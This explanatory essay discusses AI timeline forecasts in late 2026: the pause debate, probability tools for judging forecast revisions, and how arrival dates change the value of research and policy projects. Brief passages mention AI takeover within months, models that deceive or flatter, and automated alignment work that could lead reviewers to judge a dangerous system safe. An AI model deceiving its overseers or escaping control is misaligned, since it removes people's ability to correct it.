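In November 2026 MIRI launched a campaign with an agency called Don't Panic, including a cinema film and outdoor advertising in New York. Its chief executive said the public had never agreed to the risks of superintelligence. The launch came within days of the METR report, but a cinema campaign takes longer than that to prepare, so MIRI must have based it on earlier beliefs.

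Some people who shared MIRI's aim doubted its execution. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) welcomed the spending on communication but complained that the film never defined superintelligence or explained why it would kill anyone. Viewers would learn that extinction is bad, but they presumably knew that already. Another commenter thought the film was fine as it was, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies. Moving from mathematics to advertising has a real drawback for MIRI, which now has to be good at something quite different.

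### Whether to prepare for a race or stop it

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, thinks much of the community has now gone too far in MIRI's direction. In October 2026 he published an essay on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, against a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supporters of SURA believe that an AI company that takes alignment seriously should stop work even if its rivals continue, that employees who take it seriously should resign, even if they work on safety, and that a country that takes it seriously should unilaterally restrict AI, even if China does not.

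Alexander contrasts two broad plans. Plan A is a global pause. Plan C is for a world without one, where the outcome depends largely on the companies that care most about alignment. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes Plan C. The careful companies race to get ahead of the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and use the time to make one system as safe as possible. They release that system just before their less careful rivals catch up.

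According to Alexander, the community's traditional strategy was to support Plan A while preparing for Plan C. He thinks Plan A is best but will probably fail, so many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for verifying an agreement. Plan C needs companies full of people who care about alignment, and it becomes much harder if those people resign. He believes rationalists and effective altruists have nonetheless reached a consensus for SURA.

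Forecasts of shorter timelines explain only part of this change. Alexander published before METR released its report, so the November revisions can't have caused the change he was describing. He lists four beliefs that could justify SURA. One is that racing uses up years the world needs, and it is the only one about time. The others are that alignment is close to hopeless, at least in a race, that building such a dangerous thing is wrong in itself, and that resignations help bring about a pause.

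Events earlier in the autumn had given people new reasons to believe some of this. Axios reported that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. This is evidence about how hard alignment and monitoring are, and it would have worried people even if their timeline forecasts had stayed the same.

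Mowshowitz accepts that the world may well end up in Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he denies that the community has agreed to work only on Plan A. He also thinks Alexander exaggerates the conflict between the plans, since many of the disputed actions help both, and a moderate version of SURA would probably improve the chances of Plan C too.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In a stronger version, a company could stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else joined in. Alexander might reply that a company should instead promise to pause if others do. Irving thinks such a promise could be harder to get than an actual pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions,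 which companies rarely do.

Buterin's objection is mainly moral. He notes that Alexander used to recommend methods that favour whoever is right, such as open argument, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as force. Racing to be the first to build a powerful AI is a method of the second kind. Buterin argues that Plan C differs little in practice from the openly nationalist view that the good side must win the race. He says he has medium confidence in all of this.

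Alexander's answer, part of which appears in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), narrows the gap a little. His first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the companies most committed to alignment, which he concedes might fail.

Timelines matter more to the argument in *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), which takes Alexander's side. Nicholas Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He wants the leading companies to keep their lead so that they can take costly precautions, and he expects trailing companies to catch up and take more risks if the leaders pause. If he came to expect superintelligence in 2027, he would lose the first premise, which is his most important, but keep his argument about trailing companies. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker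 says his views are independent.

After the METR report, several people with short timelines called for a pause. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would make it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially pace development. Their reasons, besides the date, were that companies are not on track to align such a system and that China could probably steal the method for training it.

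Their call was a change in urgency more than direction, since the AI Futures Project had been working on pacing for several months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, lists the project's preferred steps in order. First, AI companies should pause research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. Governments should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, American development should resume as slowly as it can without falling behind.

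Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had written the day before that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland disagrees with him mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei seems to think that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks alignment would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement would probably be necessary.

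## How much of a change in the forecasts should a community believe?

By mid-November 2026, several of the field's best-known forecasters had all moved their dates earlier in the space of about two weeks, and some of them wanted a pause. How far everyone else should follow depends on why the forecasts changed. Forecasts can change because of news about AI, but also because of a corrected formula, a redefined milestone or a year in which nothing happened. Simple probability theory helps separate these causes.

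### Updates that a forecaster can see coming

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will exist by the end of 2028, but expects to say 50%, on average, next month. She should say 50% now. If she is using all her information, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities she might give next month, weighted by how likely she is to give each one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

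Kokotajlo came close to breaking this rule in December 2025. He mentioned in an AI Futures Project blog post that private information had pushed him towards somewhat earlier dates, but he left his median unchanged and wrote that he expected his next update to be in the same direction. Three months later he moved his Automated Coder median more than a year earlier. New models explain at least some of that move, but if the private information explains part of it, he could have made that part in December.

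The rule constrains only the average change, so a forecast can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Someone who gives a 10% chance that a company will announce an Automated Coder this year can be nearly sure that next month's figure will be slightly lower, because the month will probably pass without an announcement. The small chance of a jump to 100% balances the likely small fall.

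A long run of changes in one direction is only weak evidence of a mistake. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Lifland's past medians for AGI, which moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Some of this movement corrected earlier misjudgments, as he admitted in 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two well-known benchmarks. But if AI is coming early, most of the evidence will point that way, and even an ideal forecaster who started at 2060 would move their median earlier repeatedly.

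### Why the date can stay ten years away

Forecasts can keep putting advanced AI ten years away, as sceptics like to say they do, without any error. If AI has a 6.7% chance each year of reaching a milestone it hasn't yet reached, the chance of still waiting after n years is 0.933 to the power n, which falls to one half after ten years. The median forecast in 2026 is therefore 2036. If the milestone still hasn't been reached in 2031, the same calculation gives 2041.

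By contrast, this forecaster's probability that AI will arrive by a fixed date falls as time passes without its arrival. In 2026, she gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2036. If AI still hasn't arrived in 2031, she gives 29%. This fall doesn't violate the martingale rule, because in 2026 she also gave a 29% chance that AI would arrive by 2031, which would raise the probability to 100%. The average of 100% and 29%, weighted by the 29% and 71% chances of those two outcomes, is 50%.

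Few forecasters assume that the chance is the same every year, but their medians also move later as time passes without the AI they are predicting. Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast for AI that matches top experts has a median of 2030. It gives a 72% chance that such AI will not have arrived by January 2029, and a 35% chance that it will arrive in the four years after that. If it had not arrived by January 2029 and he had learned nothing else, his new median would be just after January 2033, because 35% is slightly less than half of 72%. His median would have moved back about three years in almost three years.

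This kind of drift is slow, though. If a forecaster gave a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within a year and it doesn't arrive, her new median is her old 55th percentile, which is often only months later than her old median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and the passing of one year can explain only a small part of that change.

Waiting can also make a forecaster less certain. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its range of dates for an Automated Coder. One of the forecasters replied that it should on average, but the range might well widen if timelines turned out longer, because the probability would spread over many more years.

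### How much movement is too much?

A forecaster who keeps changing her mind should, on average, end up more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this idea into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. The test applies to a sequence of probabilities for one yes-or-no event. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a forecaster obeys the martingale rule, her expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

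The proof is that when a forecast goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). The average value of q is p, so this expression averages zero.

In four successive quarters, a hypothetical forecaster gives chances of 50%, 20%, 30% and 60% that a Superhuman AI Researcher will exist by the end of 2028.

| Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty | Fall in uncertainty |
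|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | | 0.25 | |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| Total | 0.19 | | 0.01 |

Her movement was 0.19 and her uncertainty fell by 0.01. After three changes of mind, she is almost as unsure as when she began.

One sequence can't prove that she made a mistake, even if it looks bad, because the two quantities are equal only on average. Someone betting that two coin tosses will both be heads starts with a 25% chance of winning. If the first toss is heads and the second tails, the probability rises to 50% and then falls to 0%. The movement is 0.31, compared with an expected 0.19, even though the bettor did nothing wrong.

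Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a rational forecaster starts at 50% and follows a question until it is resolved, her total movement over that one sequence has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. Their numerical work suggests that the real 5% threshold is nearer 1.31. The invented forecaster would need about fifteen swings of 30 percentage points to reach 1.31. Pooling many sequences gives a more sensitive test, but they recommend it only when the combined movement is at least 3, which would take sixteen sequences like hers.

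Most published AI forecasts don't suit this test because they give dates instead of probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected dates could come from a rational forecaster. Dates have no fixed scale, so a reader also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was at the start. If her initial distribution had a standard deviation of ten years, the squared changes in her expected date should add up to 100 on average by the time the milestone arrives, enough for 25 changes of two years each. The changes in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians therefore can't show by themselves that either overreacts. Quarterly probabilities for the same event by the same date would be much more useful.

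The test also fails to detect some kinds of ignorance. A forecaster who never reads the AI companies' documents can easily pass it, because she has the same beliefs as a rational person who never had access to those documents.

Ordinary forecasters seem to revise their predictions too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people's predictions about nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised a lot on one event tended to do so on others. But prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount once Augenblick and Rabin had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

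### Do good forecasters take small steps?

In a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015, people who made frequent, small changes to their forecasts were more accurate than people who made large, infrequent ones. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 of the participants in *Small steps to accuracy*. The first group scored about half a standard deviation better than average, and the second about half a standard deviation worse. The average forecaster gave two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters gave about five and moved by 11 points.

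When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with smaller changes, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy, but only by 0.3%. The people who made small changes did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction, so a poor first forecast still needs a large change.

This seems to conflict with the finding that forecasters move too much. Atanasov and colleagues ran Augenblick and Rabin's test on their own data and also found too much movement on average, though not among forecasters who updated in small steps. The two results can both be right, because a forecaster who starts with a careless guess has to move a lot later and may still not move as far as the evidence justifies.

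The tournament is also an imperfect guide to AI. Half of its questions were open for 81 days or less, and much of the relevant news was subtle, such as a shift in public mood. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the results might not hold where large shifts are common, such as in drug trials, which release their data in a few very informative steps. METR's report on Anthropic was more like a drug trial, because eleven weeks of work on mostly private data came out on one day.

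*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports evidence from an experiment, betting markets and financial markets that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. If AI forecasters do the same, they probably overreacted to individual interviews and benchmark scores during the pessimistic autumn of 2025. Whether they underreacted to the METR report depends on how strong that evidence was.

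### How much of November was news?

The AI Futures Project's model had given the November speed-up a less than 4% chance. Events with a 4% chance happen about one time in 25, so a single surprise doesn't refute a model. But it can greatly reduce how much trust the model deserves if a plausible alternative would have predicted the event.

For example, suppose a forecaster had 80% confidence in the model and 20% in a rival view that gave the speed-up a 40% chance. Before November, the chance that the model was right and the speed-up would happen anyway was 80% of 4%, or 3.2%. For the rival view, it was 20% of 40%, or 8%. Once the speed-up has happened, confidence in the model should fall to 3.2 / (3.2 + 8), or about 29%. The forecaster should now rely mostly on the rival view but not discard the model yet.

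The calculation treats the speed-up as a fact, but METR said that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to combine the evidence. Lorica adds that much of that evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. If the true speed-up from AI was closer to 1.3 than to 1.7, the model did less badly.

Mowshowitz thinks that attentive people should have been less surprised. On 18 November he agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but wrote that many of the changes looked like people making up for a past failure to update. He asked what they had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic, and said they should have made many of these updates months before. Nine days earlier, he had written that the doubled pace was "obviously" what had been happening, and that it was consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying.

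This complaint follows from the martingale rule, because a reader who could predict the report's findings should have changed their forecast before it came out. Readers had plenty of warning, including Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 and Todd's review of past forecasts. Cotra also points to the filing for Anthropic's share sale, which appeared only days before METR published. In it, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

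But an outside check can still change the forecast of someone who already tends to believe a company's account of its own products. Suppose a reader thought in October that there was a 60% chance that Anthropic's claims were right. She would put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 at 70% if they were right and 30% if they weren't, so her October forecast should have been 54%. If METR then completely convinced her that the claims were right, she should have moved to 70%, a rise of 16 points. Another reader with the same views who was still saying 30% in October would rise 40 points, but she should have made 24 points of that change by October.

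So Mowshowitz is right about the second reader but too hard on the first. Both should now plan around 70%, and he agrees that past mistakes matter less than what happens next. But a funder who judged the news by the size of the second reader's jump would greatly overestimate how much had changed in November. A big jump also gives no reason to expect another one in December.

Mowshowitz also worries that some people have shortened their timelines too much. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and thinks it a mistake to treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He thinks a plan needs to work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.

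### Counting one report several times

Four respected forecasters who all move their timelines earlier in the same fortnight may be reacting to the same report, in which case their moves are not four independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a reader starts at even odds between early and late arrival, and a report is three times as likely to appear if arrival is early. The report should move her to odds of 3 to 1 for early arrival, or 75%. If she treats four forecasters' reactions to it as four independent reports, she multiplies her odds by three for each one and reaches 81 to 1, or almost 99%.

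Much of the November movement came from the METR report, which Lifland and colleagues name as their biggest influence. The forecasters who reacted to it had also talked to each other. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her analysis and Greenblatt for help with the modelling. In mid-2024, a quieter period, Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035. He recalls that this was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines.

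Forecasting methods have the same problem. Most of the methods Lifland and colleagues used in November start from METR's findings or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those sources would affect nearly all of them at once.

At the end of November, Tadepalli (2026) claimed to have found such an error. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he questions METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and when AI makes them more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power. In his formula, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. When he allows for the extra computing power, AI's share falls below 50%, and he says this result doesn't depend on the exact formula.

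METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from computing power for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, the pace of progress has still doubled, but AI's contribution is smaller. On the scale Lifland and colleagues used to get 1.7, a share of 50% would give 1.4. Everyone who relied on the 80% would then have to revise in the same direction.

Each forecaster still adds something to the report by deciding what follows from it. Davidson read the same pages and was less convinced that progress would keep accelerating. A reader can count METR's evidence once and use the differences between forecasters to judge how much depends on interpretation. Google DeepMind's report of steady progress is separate evidence, and internal data from one more laboratory would be more informative than several more reactions to Anthropic's.

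### When the model changes and AI doesn't

The AI Futures Project's move to later dates in December 2025 had little to do with events. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a "superhuman coder" and the new one gave December 2031. The project broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Reason for the later date | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
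| The leading company's computing power and workforce grow more slowly | 1 year |
| The model now counts computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| New settings, mostly for METR's task-length measure | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the total came from AI doing worse than expected on the task-length measure. Part of the first item came from fixing a bug and part from noticing that the old model left out diminishing returns to software research.

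The project also replaced its milestone, the superhuman coder, with the Automated Coder. The superhuman coder had to match what a company could do with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best and working 30 times as fast. The Automated Coder doesn't have to meet that standard.

Press coverage then exaggerated the change. The AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian and other newspapers had compared the year it had previously considered most likely with a new median, and had presented results from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The project's record of his older forecasts also needs careful reading, because it gives medians for different events. During 2020, the figure moves from 2050 for human-level AI to 2030 for the point of no return.

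The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates in April 2026 for several reasons. It changed its estimates of the doubling time and of what an Automated Coder would need, added results for new models, and switched to a new version of METR's measure. The results for new models gave new information about AI. The switch changed how AI was measured, and it also made the trend look faster.

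Someone who trusted the old model should accept the correction, because fixing a bug improves a forecast as surely as a new measurement does. But a date that moves five years because of modelling choices could move back just as easily. The largest item in the December breakdown was the assumption that AI would speed up research only modestly before it had fully automated coding. Eleven months later, METR's report contradicted that assumption more directly than any other. A funder who had switched to slower projects in January because of the new dates would have been relying largely on that assumption.

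## How does the arrival date affect the value of a project?

Once a funder has decided how far to believe a new forecast, she has to work out how it changes the value of the projects she is considering. The simplest way to calculate a project's value is V = B × S, where B is the project's benefit if it finishes in time and S is the probability that AI hasn't reached the milestone by the time the project takes effect. Statisticians call S the survival probability.

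After *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, Ord thought AI was too close for another book to be worth writing. He explains in his Forethought essay that he changed his mind because he sees only about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will come within the five years a book takes, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline.

How much value a project loses depends on the forecast. Under Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, which was for a different milestone, a book begun that spring would have kept 37% to 50% of its value.

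The formula also assigns full value to a project that takes effect the day before AI arrives. That is roughly right for a safety test that a company needs to run once, but wrong for anything whose benefits build up over many years. For example, in 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. It took 17 years to grow to more than 10,000 members.

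Suppose AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year. A five-year project has a 77% chance of finishing first, and people would then have an average of 20 years to use it before AI arrives, so its expected use is 15.5 years. If the annual chance doubles to 10%, the project has a 59% chance of finishing first and the average period of use falls to 10 years, so its expected use is 5.9 years. The simple formula, which counts only the chance of finishing first, gives a loss of about a quarter, but the project's expected use falls by more than 60%.

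### When a new forecast changes the choice

A project can lose a lot of value and still be the best one available. Suppose a small group can either write a briefing for legislators, which produces 1 unit of benefit after one year, or build a research programme, which produces 3 units after six years. The group thinks there is a 95% chance that AI won't arrive within one year and a 60% chance that it won't within six. The briefing is then worth 0.95 units and the programme 1.8. A new forecast lowers the two chances to 80% and 25%. Now the briefing is worth 0.8 units and the programme 0.75, so the group should write the briefing.

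The programme is the better choice whenever its survival probability is more than a third of the briefing's. This ratio was 63% under the old forecast and is 31% under the new one, so the briefing is now the better choice. The ratio could have fallen almost by half, to 34%, without changing the decision. A revised forecast therefore changes a choice only if it crosses the threshold where the ranking changes, and a small revision near the threshold can matter more than a large one far from it.

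The chance that AI arrives within the first year doesn't affect this ranking, because both projects would then be too late. The group only needs to estimate the chance that, if AI hasn't arrived by the end of that year, it won't arrive in the next five years either.

A mistake close to the threshold also loses little. A group that ignored the new forecast and built the programme anyway would lose only 0.05 units, whereas choosing the briefing under the old forecast would have lost 0.85. If the group had already started the programme, abandoning it could easily lose more than the 0.05 gained by switching to the briefing.

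Real forecasts give similar thresholds. On Kokotajlo's March curve, a project taking effect in January 2033 had to be about twice as valuable as one taking effect in January 2029 to be the better choice, and a project taking effect in January 2037 had to be three times as valuable. These thresholds are high, but Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. His guess is based on his own timeline, which is later than Kokotajlo's, so fewer slow projects would pass on Kokotajlo's curve.

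### What unfinished work is worth

AI may be able to finish what people have started, so late work may still have some value, which the calculation so far has set at zero. If a fraction r of the benefit remains when AI arrives first, the value becomes V = B × (S + r × (1 − S)).

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that this can justify even research that people alone would need decades to make practical. When researchers eventually hand alignment work to capable AI systems, they will have to tell those systems what to work on. They can put a half-developed line of research in the prompt. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about which directions are promising.

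Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and decision-making. He contrasts it with interpretability, which examines what happens inside AI models, and with AI control, which tries to get useful work safely from models that may be misaligned. Both could be useful soon anyway.

When r is 30% for both projects, the research programme is again worth more under the new forecast, at 1.43 compared with 0.86 for the briefing. The table adds a third, even shorter forecast and a lower value of r. Each cell gives the briefing's value and then the programme's.

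| Chance that AI hasn't arrived after one year and after six | r = 0 | r = 10% | r = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 60% | 0.95, 1.80 | 0.96, 1.92 | 0.97, 2.16 |
| 80% and 25% | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.82, 0.98 | 0.86, 1.43 |
| 50% and 5% | 0.50, 0.15 | 0.55, 0.44 | 0.65, 1.01 |

In the middle row, an r of just 3% is enough to put the programme ahead, so the group doesn't need to agree on the exact figure there, but the choice in the bottom row depends on it.

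People disagree about the figure. In a comment on Nesov's post, Charbel-Raphaël says he thinks short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He writes that giving a future AI researcher half a paper on decision theory is probably better than giving it nothing, but that the time could have gone into safety work on existing systems or into governance. He also warns that r could be negative, because an unfinished agenda that is mistaken might mislead later AI researchers.

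Other commenters on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* asked who would tell the AI to continue the work. One argued that the leaders of AI companies would decide, so researchers should now concentrate on making their agendas credible to those leaders. Another replied that anyone can prompt a model that is close to the best available, as people do today. But a company that has automated its research may keep most of its computing power for itself. And if progress accelerates, a public model 90 days behind the best one could be far less capable. This lag looks more serious now than it did in spring 2025, because Anthropic's recent acceleration is mainly in its unreleased models.

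Several things have to go fairly well for r to be as high as 30%. For example, there could be a 75% chance that people can still direct AI systems and trust their work, an 80% chance that someone directs them to this agenda, and a head start worth half of the finished project. Multiplying the three gives 30%. An agenda that has no supporters inside an AI company, or that only its founder understands, should have a much lower r.

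A programme will also leave less behind if AI overtakes it in its first year rather than its sixth. Researchers can raise r by doing the most transferable parts first. One commenter suggested two such parts, a way to verify whether an approach works and evidence about whether it is likely to work.

### Which questions can wait for AI?

If AI will be able to finish a project, people might do better to leave all of it to AI. Work done now matters mostly if someone needs the result before AI can produce it. For example, a paper on how to divide up distant galaxies could be ready next year, well before transformative AI, and still be worth very little, because nobody needs the answer until AI can supply a better one.

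Human work on a question is also worth less today if AI is likely to do far more work on it before anyone needs the answer. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do a hundred times as much by then, the human work loses about half its value. If the chance is 90%, it loses about nine tenths. A researcher's best project will often still be the best after losing half its value, but usually not after losing nine tenths.

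The calculation assumes that human and AI research add up. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts this with a case where people direct and judge the work of AI researchers, so that total output is human understanding multiplied by AI labour. Suppose people have done 10 units of research and AI will do 1,000. If the two add up, one more human unit raises the total by 0.1%. If they multiply, improving human understanding by 10% raises the total by 10%. So the case for waiting is much weaker for questions on which AI would need expert supervision.

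AI needs the least supervision when a computer can check its answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a test of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days and cost about $18,000.

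Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research was already practical. But the strong model in the test was very small. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the improvement vanished on a production model, and a researcher would still have to find out why.

There are similar results for other well-defined tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that retrain models to fix one fault at a time, such as deception or flattery, and uses existing benchmarks to check the results. In mathematics, an internal OpenAI model solved ten problems that had seen no progress on their main results for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that each solution cost less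 than $2,000, but noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success. Proving a precisely stated theorem in agent foundations is therefore a good candidate for work that can wait.

Deciding which theorem would help is harder to leave to AI. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) sorts alignment research by how soon AI can take it over. He expected near-full automation of well-specified experiments within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. Open-ended technical work would follow, then turning vague worries into precise questions, and finally judging which directions matter. Making a worry precise means, for example, defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to know that a test for it measures the right thing. Africa thought AI might double people's speed at this but wouldn't replace their judgement within 18 months.

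AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives some support to this order, since it reported in August 2026 that the best agents still performed poorly at such research. Africa's dates look less secure than the order. He expected mathematical work to lag 6 to 12 months behind experiments on AI models, but OpenAI's results came less than five months later. His 18-month period also ends in September 2027, and Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher that year.

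Some questions are risky to leave to AI even if it seems to answer them well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People also make undetected errors on these tasks, but AI would produce so much research that reviewers would find it harder to notice when many results share the same mistake. They could conclude that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI had tried to mislead them.

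Work on supervising AI is therefore a poor choice to postpone. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sets the goal of AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. With such AI, people could do at least as well as they would have done alone, and much faster, but they first have to solve enough of the problem to reach that point. A commenter on the additive and multiplicative models recommends working now on ways to oversee AI, because progress on oversight would help with every other question that people want to hand over to AI.

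Work that needs calendar time is also worth starting early. One of Nesov's readers gave the example of research on ageing, where scientists need data on processes that take decades. The more data they have collected by the time AI arrives, the more AI can do. Politics has similar delays. AI can draft a bill in minutes, but legislators still have to trust the people proposing it, hold hearings and vote.

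People may also fail to give AI the questions they have saved for it. The introduction to Cotra's 80,000 Hours interview about AI companies' plans to "use AI to make AI safe" notes that the companies intend to redirect AI labour to safety at the critical time, but none has committed to a particular share. Competition would be strongest then. If a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that AI could answer a question, but only a 50% chance that a company would assign it the question, she should put the chance that AI will answer it at 45%. Her own work then keeps more than half its value.

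A pause could give people more time to work on the problems that would remain after researchers had solved alignment. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2026) lists a pause among the alternatives to direct research on these problems, along with building human-level AI assistants first and using them. It argues that anyone proposing direct research should explain why it is the best of these options if timelines are short.

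### When labour is best spent

In a 2014 essay, Ord asked which kinds of work on existential risk are more valuable early and which are more valuable late. His main reason to wait was "nearsightedness", meaning that people see distant problems poorly. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safe may find out later that it was the wrong kind, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

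He also gave four reasons to start early:

- **Course setting:** a community that is heading in the wrong direction loses less if it finds out soon.
- **Self-improvement:** people have longer to use skills that they learn early.
- **Growth:** early recruits can bring in further recruits, and early money can earn interest.
- **Serial depth:** some research has many stages, each of which has to wait for the one before. Ord was least sure how much this matters.

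Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended focusing mostly on growth, training and strategy for the next decade, then shifting to direct research. This recommendation depended on the forecasts of the time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and the most prominent AI researchers surveyed gave 2050.

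The value of growing a movement depends heavily on the arrival date. Ord suggested that an hour of early movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work. If a movement grows by 20% a year, one hour becomes about 95 over 25 years, so his figure was reasonable for the forecasts he was using. At the same rate, one hour becomes about 6 over ten years and 1.7 over three, and recruits would spend some of that time learning the subject. Nearsightedness also decreases as the date approaches. By Ord's reasoning, someone who now expects transformative AI within three years should do mostly direct work.

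When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum through the Global Priorities Project, a commenter objected that growth and research are hard to separate. The commenter argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do it, whereas merely talking about research attracts people who like to talk. Ord had partly allowed for this by accepting that some early research would help with fundraising and credibility.

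Twelve years later, a forum editor promoted the essay again and asked readers whether the community should have put more into growth and less into research over the past decade. One reader, Mjreard, agreed slightly, because he thought the community still lacked the talent and power it needed and that it had several times taken people away from projects that were making it grow.

### Allocating effort across possible dates

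Ord later added that each person's work counts for more if AI comes early, a reason for early direct work that Owen Cotton-Barratt had pointed out to him. Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) turned this into a model that compares two versions of the AI safety problem. AI arrives within 20 years in the "soon" version and in 20 to 70 years in the "later" version.

The model assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. The chance of solving it therefore rises by about the same amount each time total effort doubles, so the benefit of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to total effort. Cotton-Barratt compared the value of work aimed at early and late arrival by multiplying three ratios: how likely early arrival is compared with late, how well-aimed today's work would be in each case, and how much more total effort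 the later problem would receive. He collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of soon to probability of later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to soon, compared with later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total effort on later, compared with soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Past effort on later, compared with soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

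The first three medians multiply to 3.3, so an extra unit of work was about three times as valuable if aimed at early arrival, even though early arrival was much less likely.

That calculation assumes that work today doesn't attract more work tomorrow. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that effort on each problem grows exponentially from the work already done. A person who raises the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher until AI arrives, and a 1% increase is worth the same on any date, so only the probabilities and the amount of past work matter. This gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work aimed at later arrival was about one and a half times as valuable.

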